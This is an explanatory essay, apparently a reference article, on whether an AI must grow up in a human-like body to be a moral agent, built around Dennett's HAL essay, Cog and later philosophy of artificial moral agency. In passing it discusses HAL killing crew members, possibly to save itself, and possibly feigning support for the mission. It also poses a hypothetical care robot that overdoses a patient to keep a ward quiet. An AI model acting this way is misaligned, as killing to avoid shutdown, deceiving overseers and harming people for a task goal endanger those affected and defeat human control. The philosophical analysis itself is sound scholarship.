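# Whether an AI must grow up in a human-like body to become a moral agent

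## Where the claim comes from

In 1996 the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), had committed murder. HAL kills the astronaut Frank Poole and three crewmen in hibernation before the surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, disconnects it. Dennett (1996), *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a draft dated 28 February, takes the question from criminal law, where a killing is murder only if the killer had a *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Because a verdict on HAL presupposes that something like HAL could exist, Dennett also asks how such a machine could be built and trained. He answers that the only practical way is to have it learn for years in a body. The finished chapter appeared in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection on the film's influence on the design of intelligent machines, as Dennett (1997), *When Hal Kills, Who's to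 Blame?*. MIT Press republished it online as Dennett (2020), *Did HAL Commit Murder?*.

Dennett (1942–2024) taught at Tufts University for nearly all his career and wrote chiefly on consciousness, intentionality and free will (Daily Nous, 2024). He was a materialist, and in his talk *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett, 1994) he called human beings "a sort of robot". He saw no law of nature that prevented a conscious machine, but he had doubts about the money and labour needed to build one.

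Dennett also had a particular robot in mind. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) proposed that the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT build a humanoid robot, with human-like shape, senses and movement, that would progress from bodily experience to increasingly abstract tasks. The robot was Cog, an adult-sized torso with arms, a moving head and camera eyes, but no legs. Dennett belonged to the Cog team, and his 1994 talk describes the plan to take the robot through an artificial infancy in which it would learn from the people around it. When he backed Cog two years later, he was supporting his own team's project.

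A *moral agent* is a being that others can rightly hold responsible, and praise or blame, for what it does. *World knowledge* is the everyday facts and know-how about things, people and situations that competent adults take for granted, such as that a full cup spills when it tips or that people mind being lied to. *Embodiment* means having a body through which one senses and acts. *Developmental learning* means acquiring abilities in stages, as a child does, with each stage built on earlier ones and with caregivers helping. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) illustrates the idea with infants between five and twelve months old who try to get a toy out of a transparent box with one open side. The infants pass through distinct phases of reaching, each improving on the skill gained in the one before. Caregivers keep the surroundings simple enough to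 learn from. "A child doesn't learn by sitting in a black box," Brian Scassellati, a graduate student on the project, told MIT News.

### Seven histories for HAL

Dennett wanted to find out what kind of past could produce an AI like HAL, so he borrowed seven candidates, most from fiction, and ranked them from most to least human.

1. *The Wizard of Oz.* HAL is no computer. An ordinary man hides behind the panels, watches screens, pushes buttons and pulls levers. Dennett puts here, as a variant, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man imitates a program by following billions of written instructions by hand.
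2. *William*, from a story by Roald Dahl. HAL is a human brain that a life-support system keeps alive in a vat. It acquired its memories and attitudes in its former body and now has artificial sense organs and limbs.
3. *Robocop in a vat.* HAL is part human brain and part computer. After an accident the brain spent some time in a robotic body and then lost that as well.
4. *Max Headroom.* HAL is a software copy of a real person's mind, with the memories and character that the person formed in an ordinary bodily life.
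5. *Cog.* HAL is silicon and metal from the start, but it has had an infancy and a childhood of its own, in which it handled real things with real hands and made friends.
6. *Blade Runner in a vat.* HAL never had a human-like body but has false memories of one, which programmers composed in enormous detail.
7. *Arthur C. Clarke's own version*, as far as the novel and film reveal it. HAL never had a body and has no illusions about that. Its knowledge of human life comes partly from programmers and partly from a short training, which Dennett compares to a bedridden infancy.

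The list ranks the cases by how human they are, but it also sorts them by whose childhood supplied the knowledge. In the first four cases, a human being grew up in the usual way and HAL inherits the result. Cog would grow up itself. In the last two cases, nobody grew up in a body, so the knowledge has to come from somewhere else, and Dennett's argument is about how much effort that would take.

Dennett rejects both ends of the list, for reasons he calls "relatively boring". Neither a hidden man with levers nor Searle with his slips of paper could work fast enough to keep up HAL's quick-witted performance. At the other end, programmers would have to write enough world knowledge into a bodiless machine to give it HAL's competence, which Dennett estimates would take "hundreds of efficiently organized person-centuries", or tens of thousands of years of one person's work. These are practical objections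 about speed and labour, and they don't show that the idea is contradictory.

In Clarke's novel, though, HAL does have a childhood of sorts, a few weeks in which it learned perfect idiomatic English. Dennett's objection is that somebody would first have to hand-code a machine without a body to the point where teaching could begin, and that this would take an impractical amount of work. He doesn't say that such a machine couldn't learn. He assumes, without separate argument, that a machine must already know a great deal before it can learn anything useful.

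Dennett is less definite about the histories between the two extremes. The false biography in the sixth would take the same kind of work as the seventh, since someone has to compose it. He does not exclude brains in vats or copied minds, and he says that the right mixture of flesh and silicon is "anybody's guess". He considers Cog the most likely platform for developing a future HAL. One advantage of Cog over the part-human candidates is that a mind that had always run on silicon could move into a spaceship's computer more easily than one that spent its early years in living tissue. Dennett accepts that such a move would leave the body behind, because his requirement concerns HAL's past. A machine that had once lived in a human-like body could be as bodiless as the film's HAL by the time it did anything blameworthy.

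### The argument in steps

Dennett never numbered his premises. Taken together, the essay and the 1994 talk give the following argument.

1. A moral agent needs world knowledge, including some understanding of the human condition.
2. Nobody can, in practice, write that knowledge into a machine by hand.
3. The only practical alternative is years of embodied learning.
4. A human-like body and a life among people give the machine the overlap with human experience that this understanding needs.
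5. Therefore the practical route to an artificial moral agent is to raise a humanoid robot.

The first premise comes almost word for word from the essay, where Dennett says the main point of a humanoid past is to supply such knowledge. He asks for only a "modicum" of understanding or empathy, and he treats it as one condition among several. A responsible agent must also have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call higher-order intentionality, and it must be free of excuses such as insanity, brainwashing or duress. So a machine could know everything a well-raised robot would know and still not be a moral agent, and this would not undermine the argument.

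On the second premise, Dennett says in the 1994 talk that any agent able to deal intelligently with people on human terms must have access to "literally millions if not billions" of separate items of world knowledge. Douglas Lenat's CYC project, which Dennett mentions in both places, was trying to enter these items by hand. Dennett objects to the amount of work involved, but his objection doesn't imply that some items are impossible to write down.

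The argument depends most on its third premise, and Dennett grew more confident in that premise over time. In 1994 he named two options, which were that programmers enter the items one by one or that the machine learns them from real dealings with the real world. He called it an "unanswered question" whether the second option would in fact avoid the hand-coding, and he described the whole team, himself included, as gambling that it would. By February 1996 he held that "the only practical way" was some version of nature's own, "years of embodied learning". He cites no result from Cog in between, only the plans for the robot and a 1988 article by the computer scientist David Waltz. The premise therefore rests on elimination, which is only as reliable as the list of options it starts from. If a machine could get its world knowledge from some source other than programmers' entries or a life of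 its own, premise 3 would be false even if Dennett was right about how much work hand-coding would take.

Premise 4 has the least support of any in the essay, which assumes that the body should be humanoid and barely explains why wheels and a gripper wouldn't do. The Cog project's team had at least two reasons. One is that people have to want to teach the machine. The team hoped that untrained visitors would spend hours with Cog, and Dennett concluded that its wants and fears should be human enough for a stranger to recognise and use. "We don't want our robots to be aliens," Rodney Brooks, who directed the project with Lynn Andrea Stein, told MIT News. The other reason is that the body affects what the resulting mind thinks. Cog's creators held, in the words of MIT News, that people and robots alike "need the form of the human body to shape human thoughts".

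These reasons require different amounts of body. An expressive face on a screen might be enough to attract teachers, but knowing what it is like to carry something heavy up a flight of stairs takes more than a face. Cog would have fallen short too, because it had no legs. The claim that human thoughts require a human shape is also much stronger than anything Dennett needed. He was arguing about labour, and this requirement, if real, would remain even if another approach took less work.

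Dennett wrote that having had a humanoid body is "a practical but not a metaphysical requirement" for HAL. Once one robot had gone through its childhood, manufacturers could copy the result like compact discs, and in principle a programmer could type out the same information without any robot. In the 1994 talk, he illustrated the idea with Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List*. Every frame is a grid of grey dots, so animators could in principle have made the whole film on computers without filming any actors. In practice, Dennett said, it is far easier to put actors into the situation and let the cameras record what they do. Growing up is likewise an efficient way to give a mind a great deal of detail that would be impractical to specify directly.

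### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine instead of writing it is older than Cog. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, proposed it in 1950, in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing guessed that a program able to play the game well would need about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind had little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers could write the mechanism and teachers could do the rest.

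Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" already contains Dennett's second premise, with a smaller estimate, and half of his third, but it does not require a human-like body. Turing remarked that his machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, and this did not much trouble him. He took the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. At the end of the paper, he described two ways to begin, either with something abstract like chess or by buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both.

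Two years earlier, in a 1948 paper that was not published until 1970, Turing had considered replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. Brooks discusses this paper in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Turing called the approach probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but dropped it as too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, and proposed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable fields. He also wrote that people learn largely from the culture of the people around them. Brooks says his own research over twenty-five years grew out of these two ideas, the embodied machine and learning from others.

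Turing and Dennett both asked which route would take the least work, but they gave opposite answers about the body. In 1948 building a body looked like the hard part. By the 1990s motors, cameras and processors had become cheap enough for a university laboratory, and Dennett thought the hard part was giving the machine its knowledge.

### How to test a claim of need

"A moral agent needs a human-like upbringing" can mean two things, and they fail under different conditions. An *essential need* holds if nothing without the feature could count as the thing in question, just as nothing without three sides could count as a triangle. One counterexample is enough to refute it, even if the example is rare, extremely expensive or imaginary, provided that it is coherent and the being in it really is a moral agent. Most of the dispute tends to be about whether the being is a moral agent, because a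 defender of the need can always reply that it only looks like one.

A *practical need* exists if every alternative is too expensive or too difficult, even if none is impossible. Imaginary cases therefore don't refute it. Dennett himself says that a programmer with unlimited time could write out HAL's whole mind, which is consistent with his claim. A practical need ends when somebody finds a practical alternative that achieves the same result. A method that delivers a tenth of the knowledge doesn't replace the upbringing unless a moral agent requires only that tenth. A practical need can also lapse as prices and techniques change, so Dennett could have been right in 1996 about the methods then available and wrong about those of a later decade.

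Cog's record bears on the claim less directly than one might expect. If Cog had grown up into a responsible adult, it would have shown that embodied learning is enough, but not whether something else would also have worked. If it had learned almost nothing, the claim that no other route is practical could still be true, because it may be that no route is practical. Dennett allowed for this in 1994, when he said he would not bet against the sceptics who expect that nobody will ever build a conscious robot. His third premise could be overturned only from outside robotics, by a machine that acquired the knowledge by a practical route without having a childhood.

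## What moral agency requires

Dennett's first premise is that a moral agent needs world knowledge. Few philosophers who write about artificial moral agents deny this outright, but they disagree about how much of moral agency consists of such knowledge. If it is a small part, a robot raised for years would gain knowledge it needs but still lack most of what moral agency requires.

### Guilty minds and chess machines

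Dennett starts from the legal concept of *mens rea*. The dictionary entry he quotes lists purposes, beliefs and negligence as the culpable states, and none of these is a feeling. A killer who feels no remorse is as guilty as one who does. Spock, the *Star Trek* officer known for lacking emotion, could therefore fully meet the requirement. Dennett thought that many computer programs already had purposes and beliefs in a minimal sense.

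Dennett's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. He calls it an intentional system, meaning that we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He credits the win to Deep Blue rather than to its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, just as Kasparov's wins are credited to him and not to his teachers. With Kasparov attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, which Dennett says Hsu would never have dared to do.

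Deep Blue could not be guilty of a crime, because it could only play chess. It could not even consider cheating. A human grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and others might blame one who refused. Deep Blue could face such a choice only if it knew about lives and promises outside the game, and could perceive and respond to far more of the world in real time. This much supports the first premise, because an agent's knowledge limits what anyone can blame it for.

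Dennett also requires higher-order intentionality, or beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. A machine with many projects at once would have to watch its own thinking for bad habits and dead ends. Deep Blue avoids searching the same branch twice, but its designers built in that policy, and as far as Dennett knew the machine could not examine or criticise it. HAL apparently can examine his own thinking. He remarks that he has never seen anything quite like the fault he is investigating, so he both reacts to the fault and notices that it is new to him, and he complains of a suspicion he can't get rid of. The same capacity makes deceit possible. HAL may mean it when he professes enthusiasm for the mission, or he may be trying to save himself, and Dennett thinks that any being able to mean such a thing must also be able to fake it.

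Very little of the capacity for beliefs about beliefs is world knowledge. Whether a machine could have beliefs about its own beliefs depends on how its mind is organised, however many facts it knows. Dennett adds that self-monitoring and self-criticism would make a machine teachable. If so, a robot would need some of this capacity before it could benefit from a childhood. Beliefs about other people's beliefs do require world knowledge, since a machine would get most of them wrong unless it knew a good deal about people.

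### Which excuses depend on knowledge

Even an agent that meets these conditions may have an excuse, and Dennett tries four of them on HAL.

The first is insanity. One of the astronauts says that HAL acts as if he had emotions because he is programmed that way. Dennett thinks this could mean that the programmers gave HAL stock phrases to drop into conversation, or that they gave him internal states that redirect his attention and reorder his priorities, as the Cog team planned to do with virtual hormones. A machine with such states could break down much as people do, even if it had all the facts, and Dennett says that a diagnosis of this kind should reduce its responsibility.

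Whether an agent has been brainwashed depends on whether it can still think for itself, and Dennett takes this to mean that it can still respond to reasons and new evidence. A brainwashed agent may have plenty of information but can't use new information. The only sign that HAL has lost the ability to think for himself is that he makes a mistake, although his makers call the 9000 series incapable of error. Dennett gives this little weight because a heuristic program saves time by leaving some possibilities unsearched, so it can always make mistakes.

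Duress, by contrast, presupposes knowledge. People excuse someone who kills in self-defence because that person understood the situation and had an overwhelming reason to act.

Ignorance can excuse an act. Dennett compares HAL's disconnection to a coma, and he would call it assault rather than murder because the memory boxes were removed, not smashed. If HAL's trainers never told him that such a state exists and can be reversed, he may have believed he was fighting for his life. His ignorance would then support a plea of self-defence and shift some of the blame to the trainers.

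Not knowing a relevant fact excuses an agent for a particular act. Toddlers lack so much of the relevant knowledge that nobody holds them responsible at all, and Dennett's premise extends the excuse of ignorance to cases like theirs. Negligence limits the excuse, because people can be culpable for not knowing what they should have known.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) set the least demanding standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. An agent must be interactive, so that it changes state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, so that it can change state without one; and adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which its states change. Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features an observer chooses to describe it. They define morality as a threshold on those features, so an agent is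 good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" and extend it to animals and organisations. The agent needs almost no knowledge of the world, because whoever sets the threshold can supply the knowledge of what counts as harm. They separate moral agency from responsibility, which also requires the right intentional states. Their standard picks out systems whose conduct people can assess as good or evil, so it does not compete with Dennett's account of which systems people can blame.

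Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency cannot be separated from responsibility, because to identify a moral agent is already to identify a fitting target of praise or blame. She also objects that tornadoes operate without human help, but this counts only against treating autonomy as sufficient for moral agency, and Floridi and Sanders also require adaptability.

### Consciousness and feeling

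In a 2009 paper, Kenneth Einar Himma sets out what he takes to be the usual view, that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. On his account, knowing right from wrong takes several abilities. The agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and must grasp basic principles, such as the one against harming people without cause. It must also be able to tell which facts make a principle relevant, and to apply the principle correctly to clear cases. These last two abilities depend on knowledge of the world. Someone who knows that killing is wrong, but not what happens when a person pulls the trigger of a loaded gun, can't apply the rule to shooting someone.

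Himma then argues that all this presupposes consciousness. He says it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. That is a good reason not to punish an unfeeling machine, but a weaker reason to think it blameless, because someone can have done wrong and be to blame even when saying so would achieve nothing.

Véliz argues that moral agency requires *sentience*, which she defines as the capacity, at a minimum, to experience pleasure and pain. Her argument does not depend on what praise and punishment achieve. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experience. Véliz describes a moral zombie that gives to charity, respects people's rights and sometimes betrays people, without feeling anything. She accepts that such a creature is conceivable but denies that it could be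 a moral agent. If it is standing on a woman's foot and she asks it to stop because it hurts, it may move, but Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason for moving if it has never felt pain itself.

Véliz argues that nobody understands what it means to inflict pain without having felt some. She also follows David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value". Only her claim about understanding pain bears on Dennett's premise. It makes the required knowledge harder to acquire, since a complete description of pain would leave something out. Véliz thinks a sentient machine would probably need a body similar to a human one, which would give the body a role that Dennett never claimed for it.

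Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, require still more of a moral agent. It must live within a moral culture, have a suitable body, be alive in the sense of continually producing and maintaining itself, be conscious of itself, and have sophisticated concepts, including a concept of morality. It must also be able to communicate its moral agency to others. They require a body but allow that the agent's history could in principle be highly unusual, which is nearly the reverse of Dennett's view that a HAL could give up its body once it had the right past.

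### Semler's case against the consciousness requirement

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that none of them requires experience. The first is intentional action, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. People hold many of these, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country, without feeling anything. The second is having moral concepts. The third is responsiveness to moral reasons, which means noticing what matters morally in a situation, treating it as a reason, and being able to decide differently when the reasons differ. The fourth is moral understanding, which Semler describes as the ability to follow, give and extend explanations of why something is wrong.

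The hardest case is the concept of pain. Semler says there is a third-personal concept of pain, the one people use when somebody else is hurt. A being with only this concept could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations and how to fulfil them. Véliz requires only that an agent have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not that it have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that anyone who holds this view must explain why a little acquaintance with pain lets an agent understand the rest of morality when extensive knowledge about pain does not.

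Semler's standard fits Dennett's premise better than its rivals do. Having moral concepts, noticing what matters and explaining why it matters all take knowledge, much of it about people. But Semler's argument is less conclusive than its title suggests. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof. Philosophers who base responsibility on emotion will not accept the four capacities as a complete list. Semler and Véliz also draw opposite conclusions from the same zombie case. Semler sees no reason not to hold a zombie responsible if it knows that it has done wrong, can say why and offers compensation. Véliz holds that no zombie can do anything for a moral reason. The case can't settle their disagreement, because each interprets it according to a prior view about feeling.

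### Functional criteria for language models

Recent work applies such standards to language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) takes functional criteria from Dennett's account of free will. On that account, an agent is free if it can deliberate and respond to reasons, even if prior causes determine everything it does. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas, then added personal relationships or social pressure. The models changed their judgements and revised answers that conflicted with earlier ones, and Porter concludes that they show features of moral agency. However, the test is easy to pass, because Porter would have rejected the hypothesis only if the answers had stayed the same, and a system could change its answer just because the wording had changed. Porter also says the models experience discomfort at their own inconsistencies,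 but a revised answer can't establish that.

Semler's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, includes a version of the argument about consciousness, but holds that existing language models lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. So a standard that doesn't require consciousness can still exclude the language models of its time. The essay *Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects Véliz's argument from sentience, but also denies that current systems can bear responsibility on any of three major accounts of it.

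Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, avoids the dispute by assuming that language models are not moral agents and asking when they simulate moral agency well enough to be used. His ten criteria include sensitivity to context, openness to correction and agreement with widely accepted moral norms. A system that met them would need a great deal of world knowledge and would be fit for a job, but Brophy would still hold designers, companies or regulators responsible. Language models' results on tests of moral judgement are evidence about their knowledge, so they belong in the discussion of ways to acquire it.

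### Do people blame machines for what they know?

The philosophers disagree about when blame is justified, but Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), studied when people assign it. They focused on recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk of causing harm. They recruited 374 people in the United States through an online labour market and kept the 347 who passed an attention test and a comprehension check.

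Each participant read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20% probability that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. Kneer and Stuart wrote three versions of the robot and two outcomes, and each participant saw one of the six combinations. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health. The middle version also had concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people think and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The most advanced version also had something analogous to emotions, which it had learned by, for instance, associating distress with a low battery. The story ended either with nobody hurt or with many people seriously ill.

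Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether Jarvis knew it was risking people's health, whether using the fertiliser was wrong, and how much blame Jarvis deserved. The simplest robot scored significantly lower on knowledge and blame than the middle and advanced robots, which did not differ significantly from each other on either. With the effect of the outcome set aside, the type of robot accounted for about 35% of the variation in the knowledge ratings and about 13% in the blame ratings. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant main effect on the ratings of Jarvis.

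The difference in knowledge ratings follows almost directly from the stories, since a robot without the concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health. The difference in blame is more informative, and it fits Dennett's premise. Kneer and Stuart say participants judged the robot blameworthy because it had a theory of mind, but the middle robot also gained new concepts and the ability to converse, so the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the difference. The added emotions had no effect, but this is only weak evidence against Véliz, because a robot that links distress to a low battery doesn't necessarily feel anything.

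Participants rated the act about equally wrong whichever robot did it, even though they blamed some robots less than others. Semler's thesis makes a similar distinction between agents whose acts can be wrong and agents who can also be responsible for them. When the company used the simplest robot, participants thought the company more reckless and its decision more wrong, but the difference in blame narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). This is at most suggestive evidence that a cleverer machine draws blame away from its owner, which is one of Véliz's worries about calling machines moral agents.

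### A care robot and a dangerous dose

Suppose a care robot gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a sedative. Its task is to keep the ward quiet, and the patient keeps ringing her bell. In the first version, the robot knows the names of drugs, the amounts and the times, but not what any drug does to a body, and larger doses have been followed by longer silences. In the second version, it knows that this dose can stop her breathing and kill her, and that she doesn't want to die, but it gives her the dose anyway.

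| Standard | The robot does not know | The robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Not to blame | To blame, if it has higher-order intentionality and no excuse |
| Floridi and Sanders | Did evil, but is not thereby responsible | The same, unless it also has the right intentional states |
| Himma | Not to blame | To blame only if it is conscious and chose freely |
| Véliz | Not to blame | To blame only if it can feel and respond to moral reasons |
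| Semler | Not to blame | To blame, if it has all four capacities |
| Parthemore and Whitby | Not to blame | To blame only if it is also alive, embodied, self-conscious and part of a moral culture |

For the Floridi and Sanders entry, we assume that the robot has the three properties they require and that the threshold rules out harming patients. Under Porter's criteria, we would ask whether the robot puts the syringe down when a nurse objects, and whether it does so because of the reason she gives. Under Brophy's criteria, both robots are unfit for the ward, and people remain responsible.

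A human nurse who didn't know what sedatives do would be negligent, because nurses have a duty to learn this and the means to do so. The first robot had neither, so the blame falls on whoever put it on the ward. But a robot that understood medicine and human life in general, and was given a mislabelled bottle, could be a moral agent with a good excuse.

Floridi and Sanders's standard requires almost no knowledge, since knowledge makes no difference to whether they count the robot as a moral agent. On Dennett's and Semler's standards, knowledge can determine whether the robot is to blame, once it has the other capacities they list. Himma, Véliz, and Parthemore and Whitby also require world knowledge, but on their standards an unfeeling robot would not be responsible however much it knew. Véliz would also dispute that the second robot knows enough. It can predict that the patient will stop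 breathing, but it has never felt pain or fear, and Véliz would say that it doesn't understand what it is doing to the patient. Semler would answer that the robot knows that the patient will die and that she doesn't want to, and that this is enough understanding to hold it responsible.

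## How much human experience a moral agent must share

Semler and Véliz disagree about whether an agent must have felt pain. Dennett asks more broadly how much of human life an agent must share with the people it affects. He asks for only a "modicum" of understanding or empathy about the human condition, and he doesn't want to hold out for "too much commonality of experience". He points out that many people are bad at imagining themselves into the predicaments of others, and he mentions male chauvinists who can't see women as people. We still hold such people responsible for what they do.

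### The obtuse man

The chauvinist has no excuse, even though he poorly understands the people he affects. Responsibility therefore doesn't require a good understanding of them, and we shouldn't ask more of HAL than we ask of him.

This is a good argument about understanding, but Dennett also applies it to common experience, where it is much weaker. The chauvinist understands little about women but has a lot in common with them. He has been hungry, ill and afraid, and for years he depended on other people to feed him. If he talks over his female colleagues in every meeting, he probably knows from his own boss how that feels, so he has the experience he needs but doesn't use it.

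That may even be why we blame him. His ignorance is negligent, because he had the means to find out. A being that had never been hurt, frightened or ignored, and had never heard anyone explain what these are like, would have a much better excuse. So Dennett's example shows that an agent can use its experience badly and still be responsible, but it leaves open how little experience a responsible agent can have.

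Experiencing hunger and dependence is not sufficient for moral agency, because toddlers experience both and we don't hold them responsible. Whether it is necessary is still open. Ordinary human cases can't settle the question, because every adult we hold responsible was once a hungry and dependent child.

Dennett goes further in another argument, about the sixth of his histories for HAL, in which the machine has false memories of a bodily life. He argues that this machine would have exactly the same capabilities and dispositions as a being that had really lived that life, and would therefore deserve the same moral standing. On this view, a moral agent needs only the understanding that human experience usually produces, and doesn't strictly need to have shared any of that experience.

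When Dennett suggests blaming HAL's trainers for not explaining disconnection, he similarly assumes that telling HAL would have been enough. Anyone who has slept knows that a person can lose consciousness and get it back, but Clarke describes unconsciousness as "unimaginable" for HAL.

### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding the human condition" can mean knowing what harms people, knowing what the harm is like, or being moved by it. Suppose a man is running a bath for a small child. He may know that water this hot will blister the child's skin and that the child may be afraid of baths for months. He may know what a scald feels like because he has had one. And he may care enough to turn on the cold tap for the child's sake, not just to stay out of trouble.

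A person can feel pain without sympathizing with others who feel it. Véliz discusses psychopaths, who can report what other people think is right and wrong but feel no remorse and no apparent sympathy for their victims. They can feel pain, so they presumably know what a burn is like, but someone else's burn doesn't move them. Véliz adds that the more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate more pain, and that insensitivity to pain may contribute to insensitivity to others' suffering.

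A robot could know what harms people without knowing what the harm feels like. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* imagines a real C3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, with excellent detectors but no sensations. The robot asks someone to take morphine to the sick bay because Luke is in terrible pain. According to the essay, it can use words such as "Luke" and "sick bay" meaningfully, because words get their meaning from their place in a network of detection, argument and action. The essay makes an exception for "pain", which the robot would know, at best, as something people go to great lengths to avoid.

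That seems to underestimate what the robot could know. A robot that sends for morphine rather than a blanket also knows that pain comes in degrees and that certain drugs relieve it. It could learn which injuries hurt most, how long the pain lasts and how it affects a person's temper and sleep. A robot without sensations could know all this and still not know what pain is like.

Dennett's premise about world knowledge clearly requires an agent to know what harms people. He doesn't think an agent must be emotionally moved to be guilty, since Spock could be guilty of murder. It is less clear whether the agent must know what harm is like. It might need to if people work out what will hurt others by recalling what has hurt themselves. An agent with nothing to recall would then have to learn about each harm separately, which would be a practical reason to give it experiences like ours. Dennett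 doesn't give this reason, but it resembles his objection to programming world knowledge by hand.

### Learning about pain from other people

A being that has never felt pain has to learn about it from others, at least in part. Many people find it odd to take someone's word that an act is wrong, though they would take a stranger's word for the time of a train. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with relying on others in this way, including that we should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make our own judgements.

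Hills distinguishes moral understanding from merely knowing that a moral claim is true. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she takes it to consist of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Dishaw (2024) notes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent work similarly assumes that moral understanding means understanding *why* something is right or wrong. Hills also contrasts a person who is "her own moral compass" with one who merely has access to a compass, and *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* starts from this passage.

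Other philosophers are less suspicious of testimony. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives us knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that we would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the hearer cooperates with the speaker instead of simply deferring. A familiar example is a child who keeps asking "why?" until the answer makes sense.

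A being might know of pain only from what people tell it. They could tell it that scalds hurt for days, which is a fact about bodies, or that scalding people is wrong, which is a moral claim. Hills worries about taking moral claims on trust, but she calls testimony an important source of our knowledge about the world. So the being could accept the facts from others and still work out for itself that scalding people is wrong. It could explain why, and it could see that nobody should leave a pan of boiling water within a toddler's reach, even if nobody had mentioned pans. If it had only memorised the rule against scalding people, it might not think of the pan. A being that could do both would have moral understanding by Hills's standard, and by Semler's, which is very similar.

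The being couldn't explain as much as we can, though. If someone asked why it matters that scalds hurt, it could say that people in pain want the pain to stop and can think of little else. A person could add that pain feels terrible and know from experience what that means. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills can't account for the importance of first-personal experience in achieving moral understanding. If that is right, the being could have every ability on Hills's list and still lack some moral understanding. Dennett could accept this because he asks only for a modicum of moral understanding, but Véliz could not, because she thinks moral understanding depends on having felt something.

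### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a genetic form known in fewer than thirty people in the world. They have normal intelligence and can sense touch, heat, vibration and the position of their bodies, but root canals and burns don't hurt them, and one woman gave birth without discomfort. They have to learn about pain from what others say and do, as blind people learn about colour.

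In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (*Brain*, 2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how well patients born unable to feel pain judge the pain of others. When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients knew how much these would hurt as well as people who feel pain normally did. They were also about as likely to see pain in people's facial expressions.

They did worse with video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. On average they rated the pain significantly lower than the comparison group did, their ratings varied more, and they had weaker aversive reactions to the clips.

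The contrast between these results suggests that having felt pain helps people judge it when they see an injury without a verbal description. A patient who is told about a finger caught in a car door can draw on everything she has heard people say about such accidents. If she silently watches the door close on the finger, she has to judge for herself how much it hurts, and she has no similar pain to remember. This supports the idea that people partly work out what hurts others from what has hurt them, but it also shows that people can learn a great deal about pain without feeling it.

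Patients with more emotional empathy attributed more pain to others, whether they were judging faces or events. Danziger's team found no such correlation in the comparison group. One explanation is that people who have felt pain can recognise a painful injury without being especially sympathetic, whereas people who haven't must make an effort to imagine it, and sympathetic people make more effort. If so, caring about others can partly make up for a missing experience. However, a correlation can't establish this, and the condition is so rare that any group of patients is likely to be small.

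In a second study, published in *Neuron* in 2009, the team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they viewed faces in pain and injuries to body parts. One popular theory holds that we understand another person's pain by simulating it with our own pain circuits, so the researchers expected less activity in the patients' anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that respond both when people feel pain and when they see it. They also expected the patients to rely more on regions involved in taking another person's emotional perspective. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes both predictions.

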